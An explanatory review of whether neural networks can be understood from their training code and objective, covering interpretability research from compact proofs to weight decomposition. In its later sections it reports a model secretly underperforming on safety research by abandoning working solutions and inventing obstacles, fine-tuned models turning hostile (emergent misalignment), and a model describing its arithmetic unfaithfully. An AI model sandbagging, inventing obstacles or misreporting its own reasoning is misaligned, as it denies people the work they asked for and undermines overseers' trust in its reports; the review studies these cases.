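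The guarantees fell because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. The table of attention scores, for example, is a product of several matrices. One simple pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next, and the rest looks like noise. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Multiplying the matrices in full ruled out the worst case but made the proof longer. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

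This is a serious problem for the argument from a short specification. Although the idea behind a network may fit in a sentence, a reliable statement about its behaviour also depends on thousands of small numbers in which no one can find a pattern.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up papers and recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues had suggested another way forward, replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. ARC, which funded their project, has since made that work for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that starts from the distribution of possible inputs, calculates the approximate distribution of values in the first layer, and uses that to calculate the next, without ever running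 the network on an input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method also estimated the probability of some events too rare to appear in a comparable number of samples.

The method works because these networks are untrained. Their random weights produce values close to a bell curve, and the method tracks the main departures from that curve. Training can make much more specific departures important. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers, but extending the method to trained networks in general remains an open problem. In 2026 ARC launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates of random networks.

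In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC writes that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial example of the structure that training adds to a network. In principle, a short program and a random seed can reproduce AlphaZero's weights, but the researcher suspects that a useful description must also include longer programs that run faster, perhaps a series of them. ARC hopes to collect such descriptions by watching a network as it trains, partly because finished weights could, in the worst case, be as hard to read as an obfuscated program.

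### One objective and many mechanisms

If a training objective led to the same mechanism every time, people could study one network and apply the results to the rest. The networks that find the largest of four numbers come close to this, since the explanation of one held for the other 150. Other tasks leave more room for networks to learn different mechanisms.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Each had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find out which units carried the answer, the researchers let a network read one sequence and then overwrote some of its units with the values they would have had after another. If the network carried on as though it had read the other sequence, those units were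 enough. They looked for the smallest set that worked more than 90 per cent of the time:

| Units needed | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

In one network the number dropped from four to three during training, although its accuracy was 100 per cent before and after. These numbers don't necessarily mean that the networks use different algorithms. A set that works 89 per cent of the time fails the test and one that works 91 per cent passes, so a small difference can change the count. All 30 networks may also use the obvious method, storing "odd" or "even", and differ only in how many units they spread it across.

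Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks, such as remembering a value during a delay or tracking a position from a series of movements. They trained networks on the same task to a similar level of error and compared their weights, how their activity changes over time, and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training.

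When Huang and Rajan made a task harder, for instance by lengthening the delay, the networks' activity and their behaviour on long sequences became more alike, but their weights became more different. They explain the greater similarity by saying that a harder task rules out more solutions. Larger networks were more alike in activity, behaviour and weights, once the researchers controlled for how strongly training reshapes a network's internal features. Penalties that favoured sparse or simple connections also made networks more alike in all three respects.

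How much the objective reveals depends on the question. It reveals little about individual weights, and small changes in the design can affect how a network carries out the same general strategy. Similarly, positional information alone did not single out the fruit fly's gene network. The results for harder tasks and larger networks are more encouraging, because they suggest that an explanation of one network's activity will often apply to others. But all of these networks are tiny next to a language model, and networks with similar activity can still behave differently. When Huang and Rajan made training reshape the internal features more strongly, the networks' activity became more alike, but their behaviour on the longer sequences diverged.

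## Large language models, their training code and their objective

A few lines of code can generate all the examples that a network needs to learn modular addition. Large language models learn from text written by people, which no short program can produce. The code that trains them is still short, which is why Lillicrap and Kording could argue that people understand how such networks come about.

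### The length of the code, the data and the weights

Most AI companies publish neither their training code nor their data, so outsiders can't measure either. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes both for its Olmo models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, present versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. These are the sizes for the smaller version:

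| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Training code, compressed | 345 kilobytes |
| Weights, at 16 bits each | 14 gigabytes |
| Data for pretraining | 23.7 terabytes |
| Data for mid-training | 600 gigabytes |
| Data for post-training | 180 gigabytes |

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the data sizes. The code is version 2.3.0 of *OLMo-core*, Ai2's pretraining package. The count excludes Ai2's separate programs for data filtering and post-training, and general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch. Even if including them made the code a thousand times longer, it would take up only a fortieth as much space as the weights.

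The training data take up about 1,750 times as much space as the weights, so the specification is short only if it leaves out the data. Compressing the data would not change this, because good compressors shrink ordinary text by a factor of perhaps ten.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. Mid-training continues this prediction task on 100 billion tokens that Ai2 selected to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. Post-training turns the network into an assistant. The network first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally attempts problems in reinforcement learning, which makes the successful attempts more likely.

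During reinforcement learning, the network generates much of its own training text. If a program checks the answers, the only outside information is the problems, the checking program and the random choices. AlphaZero similarly trained on games it played against itself. A developer can therefore describe this stage of training briefly and still have no quick way to find out what it will produce.

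Producing the weights from the specification also takes a lot of computation. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, including post-training and evaluation. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives about 10^24 operations for the 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

The training algorithm itself can be much shorter than Ai2's package. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has written several compact versions. *nanoGPT* (Willison, 2023) describes one of about 600 lines for medium-sized models, and *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another of about 8,000 lines that can train a simple chatbot for around $100. Karpathy's *microgpt* presents the shortest, which is 200 lines of Python and uses no machine learning libraries. It trains a network with 4,192 weights to invent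 names such as "kamon" and "karai" in about a minute. Karpathy calls everything larger training programs add "just efficiency".

Microgpt trains for 1,000 steps, using one name per step. Those names come to about 7 kilobytes and the weights to about 8, so the code, data and weights are all roughly the same size. If someone replaces the names with city names or short poems, the same code trains a network that produces those instead. Reading the 200 lines of code is therefore enough to understand how the network is trained, but not what it will learn from the data.

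### Lillicrap and Kording's case for studying the training process

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people currently understand neural networks best through the training objective, the architecture (the shape of the network's formula) and the learning rule. These fit into a few pages, students can learn them, and engineers can adapt them to new problems. But the weights of a trained image classifier are of little use beyond the task it already does. Nobody can explain how the classifier tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the operations that use them.

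They also say that a real explanation would provide an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a network that plays Go or recognises images, without training it. In 2019 no such language existed.

Lillicrap and Kording expect difficulty mainly because some systems may not compress into a short list of rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody has found a short list of rules that gives strong play, although people have long tried to distil the game into textbooks. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has about 10^1600 reasonably likely games, so a rule that eliminates half of them hardly helps. They suspect that the useful rules have a "heavy tail", meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

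They expect systems with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and may know megabytes of information about each. A network that performs as well as a person has to store such facts, so in their view a short account of its computation can't also be a working model of it.

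The number of possible games is weak evidence of how hard a game is to understand. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last one wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get bigger, but the winning strategy stays short. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, in aligned columns, and makes a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column.

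Perfect Go play and facts about balloons are also hard to compress in different senses. The rules of Go are short, and a simple program could in principle find the best move by searching every possible continuation. Perfect play therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody has a short description of it that is also fast to use. Facts about balloons need many bits, but each fact is easy to understand. If a network kept its facts in a labelled table, the table would be far too long to memorise, yet anyone could look up an entry. The amount of stored knowledge explains why nobody can hold a whole language model in mind, but not why researchers struggle to read a small part of one.

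Lillicrap and Kording extend the argument to brains, which also store what they learn as changes to a huge number of connections. They recommend that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns before asking how it works. For example, researchers mapping connections could focus more on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuits, which genes probably specify, than on exactly which neurons connect to each other. Because the genome is short, they hope the rules of development and learning will be compact enough to understand.

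Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain's activity compactly, as physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a simplified model might predict something like eye movements. They also leave open the possibility that brains are easier to understand than artificial networks, for instance because brains are more modular, and that someone will eventually understand a large trained network.

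### Whether understanding the code is enough

In *What does it mean to understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) argue that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. They compare describing a network by its code to describing a brain by physics: the description may be correct, but it does not explain the behaviour of the whole.

They also dispute that compactness makes code understandable. They argue that people would understand a model's code better than its weights even if it had 10,000 lines of code and only 1,000 weights. Programmers know how each level of a program produces the next, so they can work out how a mistake in one line affects everything else, but nobody can reliably do that for a mistake in the design of a deep network. AlgZoo has since provided good evidence that a network can be hard to understand even when it has few weights. Researchers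 cannot fully explain its network of 432 weights, which is far shorter than most programs that people understand.

Ierusalem and Senin say that a real understanding of networks would let someone predict a trained network's performance from its properties. For example, someone told that the best model for a task has 100 layers could answer that 101 would be better. They also want a description that covers every level of the system and leaves nothing unexpected. That demand is too strict, since people understand the Antihydra machine's rule perfectly and still don't know whether the machine halts.

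The two sides disagree less about the weights than the reply suggests. Lillicrap and Kording never claim that reading the code explains how a trained network classifies an image. They claim that the training process is the part people can explain now, and that this knowledge is more useful. Ierusalem and Senin object that knowing the training process isn't very useful either, because engineers who know it still find good designs largely by trial and error.

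Kording has since qualified how much the code explains. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, argue that examining a training algorithm alone cannot fully explain its success. Researchers vary one another's methods each year, copy what works and drop what doesn't. A current algorithm therefore contains information from both its training data and the field's past successes and failures. They use the term "development", by analogy with biology, for everything between an algorithm's written description and the trained model.

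Thousands of failed experiments may lie behind a single line of code, such as the choice of function to apply to each neuron's output, without making the code any longer. A reader who knows what every line does may still have no idea why that choice works better than the alternatives. The specification can therefore be short and fully readable but lack important information about why it succeeds.

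### Failures that the objective predicted

A training objective should at least help predict a network's behaviour. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word in internet text will be better at producing likely text than unlikely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

One of their tasks was a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Exactly one answer is right, and a simple program can find it without knowing any English. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the test, decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

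Bayes' rule shows why such errors are to be expected if the decoding is a little unreliable. For two possible answers *A* and *B* and a coded message *m*,

P(*A*|*m*) / P(*B*|*m*) = [P(*m*|*A*) / P(*m*|*B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

Suppose the letters favour the right answer, *A*, over a wrong answer, *B*, by 10 to 1, but *B* is 50 times as common in ordinary text. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of *B*. With perfect decoding, P(*m*|*B*) would be zero and the frequency of *B* wouldn't matter.

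The researchers also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

In a follow-up paper later in 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely. Task rarity had a much weaker effect, which showed up mainly on harder versions. So the original objective still affected the model's performance after it had been trained on a different one.

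These are old models, and a current one can avoid the problem by writing and running a few lines of code. The experiments are still good evidence that an objective can reveal weaknesses that people would not otherwise think to look for. However, the objective was only enough to predict the direction of the effect, not that GPT-4 would get 13 per cent of the unlikely messages right rather than 3 or 40. The argument also does not require any account of how GPT-4 decodes a letter.

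Research on grammar gives a second example of the objective affecting what a model learns. To turn "The child who is tired is crying" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had only seen simpler sentences might instead move whichever "is" comes first. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned this second, linear rule. In 2025, other researchers used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their language models learned the rule based on sentence structure. The data alone did not determine what the networks learned, and people had to train and test networks with both objectives to find this out.

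### Behaviour that the objective did not reveal in advance

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a much less predictable effect. They trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions.

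The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but in these examples the user said they needed it for a class on computer security. This model did not become hostile. It learned to write equally insecure code, so the code alone can't account for the change. The intention the examples implied seems to have mattered.

In hindsight, the objective offers a plausible explanation. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the assistant's insecure answers, which it can do by representing the assistant as malicious. A malicious character would also behave badly in other conversations. But the model can also reduce the loss by learning only that the assistant writes bad code, and the objective alone doesn't determine which of these it will learn. Before publishing, the researchers showed a list of possible results to other AI researchers, who rated the real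 ones as highly surprising.

Very little new information can greatly improve a trained model's score on a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest program that makes a model reach a given score. They counted the program's code and any prompt, examples or additional weights, but not the original model or standard Python libraries. After pretraining alone, the models solved between 3 and 30 per cent of a set of primary-school maths problems. For the largest, Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as much information as a short paragraph) raised the score to 72 per cent.

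The program can be so short only because the pretrained weights already contain most of what the task requires. When the researchers used random weights in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, no program they tried scored above 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent after pretraining. The program lengths they report are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

Post-training shortened the programs further. The pretrained 7-billion-weight model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the maths problems, while the post-trained version hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. This may be partly because post-training had already included the training examples for that task.

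Something similar may explain the effect of the insecure code. Pretraining data contain a lot of text by and about malicious people, so a few thousand examples might be enough to bring out a character that the network can already imitate. If so, the length of an addition to the training data is a poor predictor of how much of the model's behaviour the addition will change.

In these experiments, the researchers knew which examples had caused the change. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a harder case, involving its own model GPT-6 Astra. Employees had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. OpenAI then compared matched programming tasks. The model completed about 10 per cent of graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per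 cent when they presented it as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

OpenAI had the code, the data, the objectives and the record of the training run. With these, it established that the gap grew during reinforcement learning. It also found that the drop was associated with signs of ethical doubt about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. But it did not find the exact cause.

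The case doesn't prove that the training record is insufficient in principle. OpenAI could retrain the model many times, changing one part of the process each time, and the cause might then become clear. For a model of this size, that would be extremely expensive. It would also mean experimenting on trained models rather than deducing the cause from the specification.

### What researchers have found in the weights

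If the code and the objective leave this much open, researchers have to look inside the trained network. Single neurons are a poor place to start because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, therefore trains a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. The second network has "features" in place of neurons, and each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph that shows which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the output.

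Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because replacing that step changed the answer as expected.

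When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Its training text contains many explanations of that method. The objective rewards the right answer and the usual explanation, but it does not require the explanation to describe how the model got the answer.

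The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come mostly from that quarter. Even in successful cases, a graph covers one prompt, leaves out much of the computation and describes the imitation network, which may work differently from the original. Anthropic has said that a person needed several hours to understand a graph for a prompt of only a few dozen words.

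Gaining satisfying insight into a quarter of the prompts is still an achievement for a method that no one had applied to a model of this kind before. But the researchers chose the prompts, many of them short and with a clear answer, and judged for themselves whether an insight was satisfying, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of the model anyone understands.

Studying a model's internal activity has also helped to explain the effect of training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared this activity before and after such training. They found a feature that became more active and that also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in the altered model made them rarer. This supports the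 idea that training had brought out a character the model could already imitate. But the researchers were looking for the cause of a behaviour that Betley and colleagues had already discovered.

Newer work tries to avoid the imitation network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for instance, works directly on the original weights. In a review of research on grammar in language models, Futrell and Mahowald report that researchers can now find representations of sentence structure, change them and see the effect on the output. Some of these representations work across several languages. Futrell and Mahowald add that the structures inside models are sometimes wrong and don't always generalise as people's do.

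People can also try to trace outputs back to the training data. Ettinger and colleagues say that researchers can follow Olmo 3's chains of reasoning back to the original text because its data are public. That is impossible for most models. But finding a similar passage is only a first step, since the model might have given the same answer without it.

### Expectations about explaining large models

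Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers know the process by which they grow an AI but don't understand the mind that results. Lillicrap and Kording start from almost the same premise, but they conclude that knowledge of the process is the most useful kind available. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that this knowledge gives engineers little control over what the system ends up wanting.

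The insecure code and GPT-6 Astra both support Yudkowsky and Soares's description, because in each case people knew the process well and the result still surprised them. The description is somewhat too strong for the whole field, because McCoy and colleagues predicted a pattern of errors from the process and Anthropic's researchers found out how one model adds two numbers. However, neither result comes close to establishing what a large model will do in an unfamiliar situation, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

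Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general case for pessimism in 2025. Futrell and Mahowald quote them as saying that explaining a terabyte-sized model "succinctly enough for humans to grasp" may be intractable. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers will get far by working up from neurons and circuits, and prefer to study large-scale patterns in a model's activity. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a related reason in 2018, saying that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture shows a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

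A model's size is not much better evidence of how hard the model is to understand than the size of its training code. A terabyte of readable facts would be easy to consult, yet no one has fully explained one network with only 432 weights. Hinton's argument is better because programmers did look for simple rules and failed to find them. It is evidence against a one-page explanation, but not against one with thousands of parts that people can study separately, as they do with the parts of a cell.

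Futrell and Mahowald reject the pessimism and think linguistics can help. Researchers who look for grammar inside a model need concepts such as subject, clause and case, which linguists have spent decades working out. People likewise needed the right concepts to recognise MD5 and to understand modular multiplication. Existing fields can't help where a model uses concepts that none of them has described.

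In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, likens researchers who look inside a network to early anatomists dissecting an alien organism. Physics encourages people to look for simple overall laws, while biology encourages them to examine the details. Training corresponds to evolution in this comparison. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* opens with the same idea, that the principles of evolution are simple but the mechanisms it has produced are extraordinarily intricate.

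Olah gives some reasons for hope. The same features and circuits form repeatedly in different networks, much as bats and dolphins independently evolved echolocation. If that holds generally, researchers won't have to start from scratch with each new model. Networks also contain recurring patterns like those Alon found in gene circuits. In image networks, for example, many neurons detect the same shape at different angles, and treating them as one family can make a circuit as much as 50 times simpler.

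Olah calls these analogies speculative, says they lean towards his own work and warns that he might not stand by them after more thought. He also points out that biologists' standard methods for finding recurring patterns assume that each part connects to only a few others, which isn't true of most neural networks. Unlike biologists, neural network researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly, which is a great advantage. If the comparison with biology is right, they should expect to learn many mechanisms in detail but have no short account of the whole network, as is the case for biologists studying organisms.

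Other researchers hope for a science of training, closer to physics, that would predict what a trained network can do from its architecture, its data and the amount of computation. Such predictions already work for some average scores. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) describes five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, that went through the same three stages of training. The smallest scored 27.4 on a broad set of tests and the largest scored 56.5. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

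This partly provides what Ierusalem and Senin asked for, but the trend line comes from the scores of finished models, not from the code. An average can also rise smoothly while individual abilities change abruptly. Olah mentions that in one family of language models, basic arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly at around 10 billion weights, and wonders whether a new internal method had displaced an old one. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, gradual progress on single digits can look like a sudden leap.

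Kaznatcheev and Kording propose a different kind of theory, which would explain training methods by their history. They suggest measuring which traits of an algorithm later papers inherit and which traits the field's benchmarks favour. They describe the theory as still only qualitative, like natural history before anyone knew about DNA. It might eventually explain why the training code looks as it does, but it isn't meant to explain what a particular set of weights computes.

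Researchers can connect training with mechanisms by examining a network at many points while it learns. Ai2 has released 1,707 intermediate versions of the Olmicro models, along with their data and code. Researchers can use these to find when a model begins to add correctly, look for the circuit that appeared then, and repeat the training from just before that point with different data.

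## Searching a trained network for its shortest description

A researcher who has every intermediate version of a network still needs to describe what the finished network computes. Several groups look for the shortest such description. They measure the length of the explanation, whereas the argument from a short specification starts from the length of the instructions that produced the network.

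### Understanding as compression

The search rests on the idea that understanding something means compressing it. Gregory Chaitin compares a scientific theory to a program that computes the observations. If the program is as long as the list of observations, the theory explains nothing. *Understanding as compression* (2019), by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, gives a fuller account, in which people understand something when they have a compact mental representation of it that they can use to generate the information they need. A program that computes a million digits of pi easily passes Chaitin's test but does worse on Wilkenfeld's, because nobody can run it in their head to produce the 900,000th digit.

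Critics object that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information an object contains, not how much effort it takes to understand. A compressed file of a novel is shorter than the novel and much harder to read. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) favour short explanations but accept much of this criticism. Like Finzi and colleagues, they object that the standard measure assumes unlimited computing power.

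### Two-part codes and sophistication

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns the preference for short explanations into a calculation. It chooses the model *M* of some data *D* that makes this total smallest:

L(*M*) + L(*D*|*M*)

L(*M*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(*D*|*M*) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses, of which 100 came up heads:

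| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and tails are equally likely | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heads comes up 10% of the time | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| A list of all the tosses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Ten bits are enough to state the number of heads. An ideal code then uses log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, for each head and log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, for each tail, which comes to 469 bits. A more complex model might let the chance of heads depend on the previous toss. It would need a second 10-bit number, so it would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 10 bits on the data.

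Of the 479 bits, 10 describe a pattern and 469 describe accidental details. Sophistication, a measure Moshe Koppel proposed in the 1980s, counts only the bits that describe the pattern. It is the length of the shortest model in any two-part description whose total length is close to the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A record of fair coin tosses therefore has high complexity but almost no sophistication.

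Sophistication seems closer to what people want from an explanation of a network, since the weights partly reflect random starting values and accidents of the data. But an object's sophistication can't exceed its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, so AlphaZero's weights, which have low Kolmogorov complexity, also have low sophistication. Sophistication separates patterns from accidents, but it doesn't measure how long the patterns take to work out.

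To apply MDL to a finished network, Gauderis and colleagues treat the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model. The second part of the code is then the set of corrections needed to recover the exact behaviour from the explanation. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. Gauderis and colleagues decide in advance how much error to allow, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

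Researchers have also used MDL to judge sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity in part of a model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each input, the description lists which features are active and how strongly. Counting only the active features rewards enormous dictionaries. Naming 10 active features out of 1,000 takes about 100 bits, while naming one out of a million takes only about 20, but the second dictionary is a thousand times as long. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every example and explains nothing. In 2024 Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed using MDL to avoid this. For images of handwritten digits, features for line segments scored better on their measure than features for whole digits or tiny fragments.

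### Splitting the weights into pieces

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity but leaves out how the weights produce it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, describes a method that splits up the weights themselves:

1. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far its input points in one particular direction, and adds a matching amount of one fixed pattern to the output. A remainder holds whatever the pieces miss, so that everything still adds up to the original matrix.
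2. A second network looks at the model's activity on an input and gives each piece a score between 0 (not needed here) and 1 (essential).
3. The training program weakens pieces with low scores and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A piece with score *g* may keep any share of its strength between *g* and 1. The program tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.
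4. Gradient descent adjusts the pieces and the scoring network to keep the output stable and the scores low. An extra penalty on frequently used pieces discourages any one piece from doing several unrelated jobs.

Without the third step, the method could create a separate piece for each training example that produces the right output, and mark only that piece as needed. The result would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. The third step prevents this by allowing the unneeded pieces to stay switched on in any combination, so that pieces created this way interfere with one another and corrupt the output.

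The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split up 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, and left out the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. The method used only 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 for each token.

The full set of pieces is not clearly shorter than the original matrices. Each piece has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The saving is in explaining a single token, since 205 pieces contain at most 0.8 million numbers.

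The number of pieces in use seems to reflect something about the network. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count, when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original number. By contrast, in imitation networks like those Anthropic used for circuit tracing, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

The description is only approximate. With only the pieces that scored above 0, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A short search for damaging combinations found some that changed the output moderately, and a longer search found some that changed it drastically. So some pieces that the method marks as unneeded matter in certain combinations.

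Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to line breaks and the ends of texts. The method also found a mechanism that researchers could easily have missed. Language models often have an attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, a pair of pieces spread over several heads produced much of the attention to the previous token. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended substantially to them.

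### When an explanation is too short

The researchers also studied how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", a word it gives a probability of 59 per cent. They first looked for the fewest pieces that could produce "her" with all the others switched off, and found that six were enough. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the word "lost", and two detect that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun may follow. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 90 per cent.

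That improvement is a warning sign, because a faithful account of the model shouldn't outperform it. When the researchers let the other pieces become partly active in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.05 per cent. The six pieces promote "her", but they don't include whatever suppresses competing words. When the researchers searched for a small set that could withstand such combinations, they were left with 150 pieces, and the worst case still lowered the probability to 44 per cent. They didn't try to explain all 150.

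The six-piece account still gave them some evidence that the model treats male pronouns as the default. They found a similar set of six pieces for "The prince lost his crown", and when they ran the princess sentence with those pieces, the model answered "his". But anyone who judged explanations only by their length and whether they give the right word would choose six pieces over 150 and get the mechanism wrong.

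*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also tests whether the pieces help people change the model. The researchers edited one piece by hand to make the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but ordinary further training on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They acknowledge that they chose a favourable case.

They also concede that a short list of active pieces is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, because the list doesn't show how the pieces' outputs interact at a neuron. For example, a neuron might respond to two pieces together but to neither alone. The researchers drew attribution graphs of the pieces, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without the model itself. They prefer pieces that are simple in form and rarely needed, but say they lack a principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

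Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, shorten the list of connections instead. They replace a weight matrix with the product of two matrices that contain many zeros, so that each unit between them reads from few inputs and writes to few outputs. They tested this on models with up to 27 billion weights, mostly replacing one matrix at a time. When the replacements were equally accurate, their method generally needed fewer connections than rival methods to reproduce a behaviour, and less than 1 per cent of the data. The original version of Goodfire's method wasn't accurate enough in these tests for a fair comparison of circuits, so they compared theirs with a modified version.

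### Training networks to have short explanations

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to be sparse from the start in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without losing accuracy. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

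One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and mislead the model, and their test confirmed this. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that the explanation may apply beyond the sparse model.

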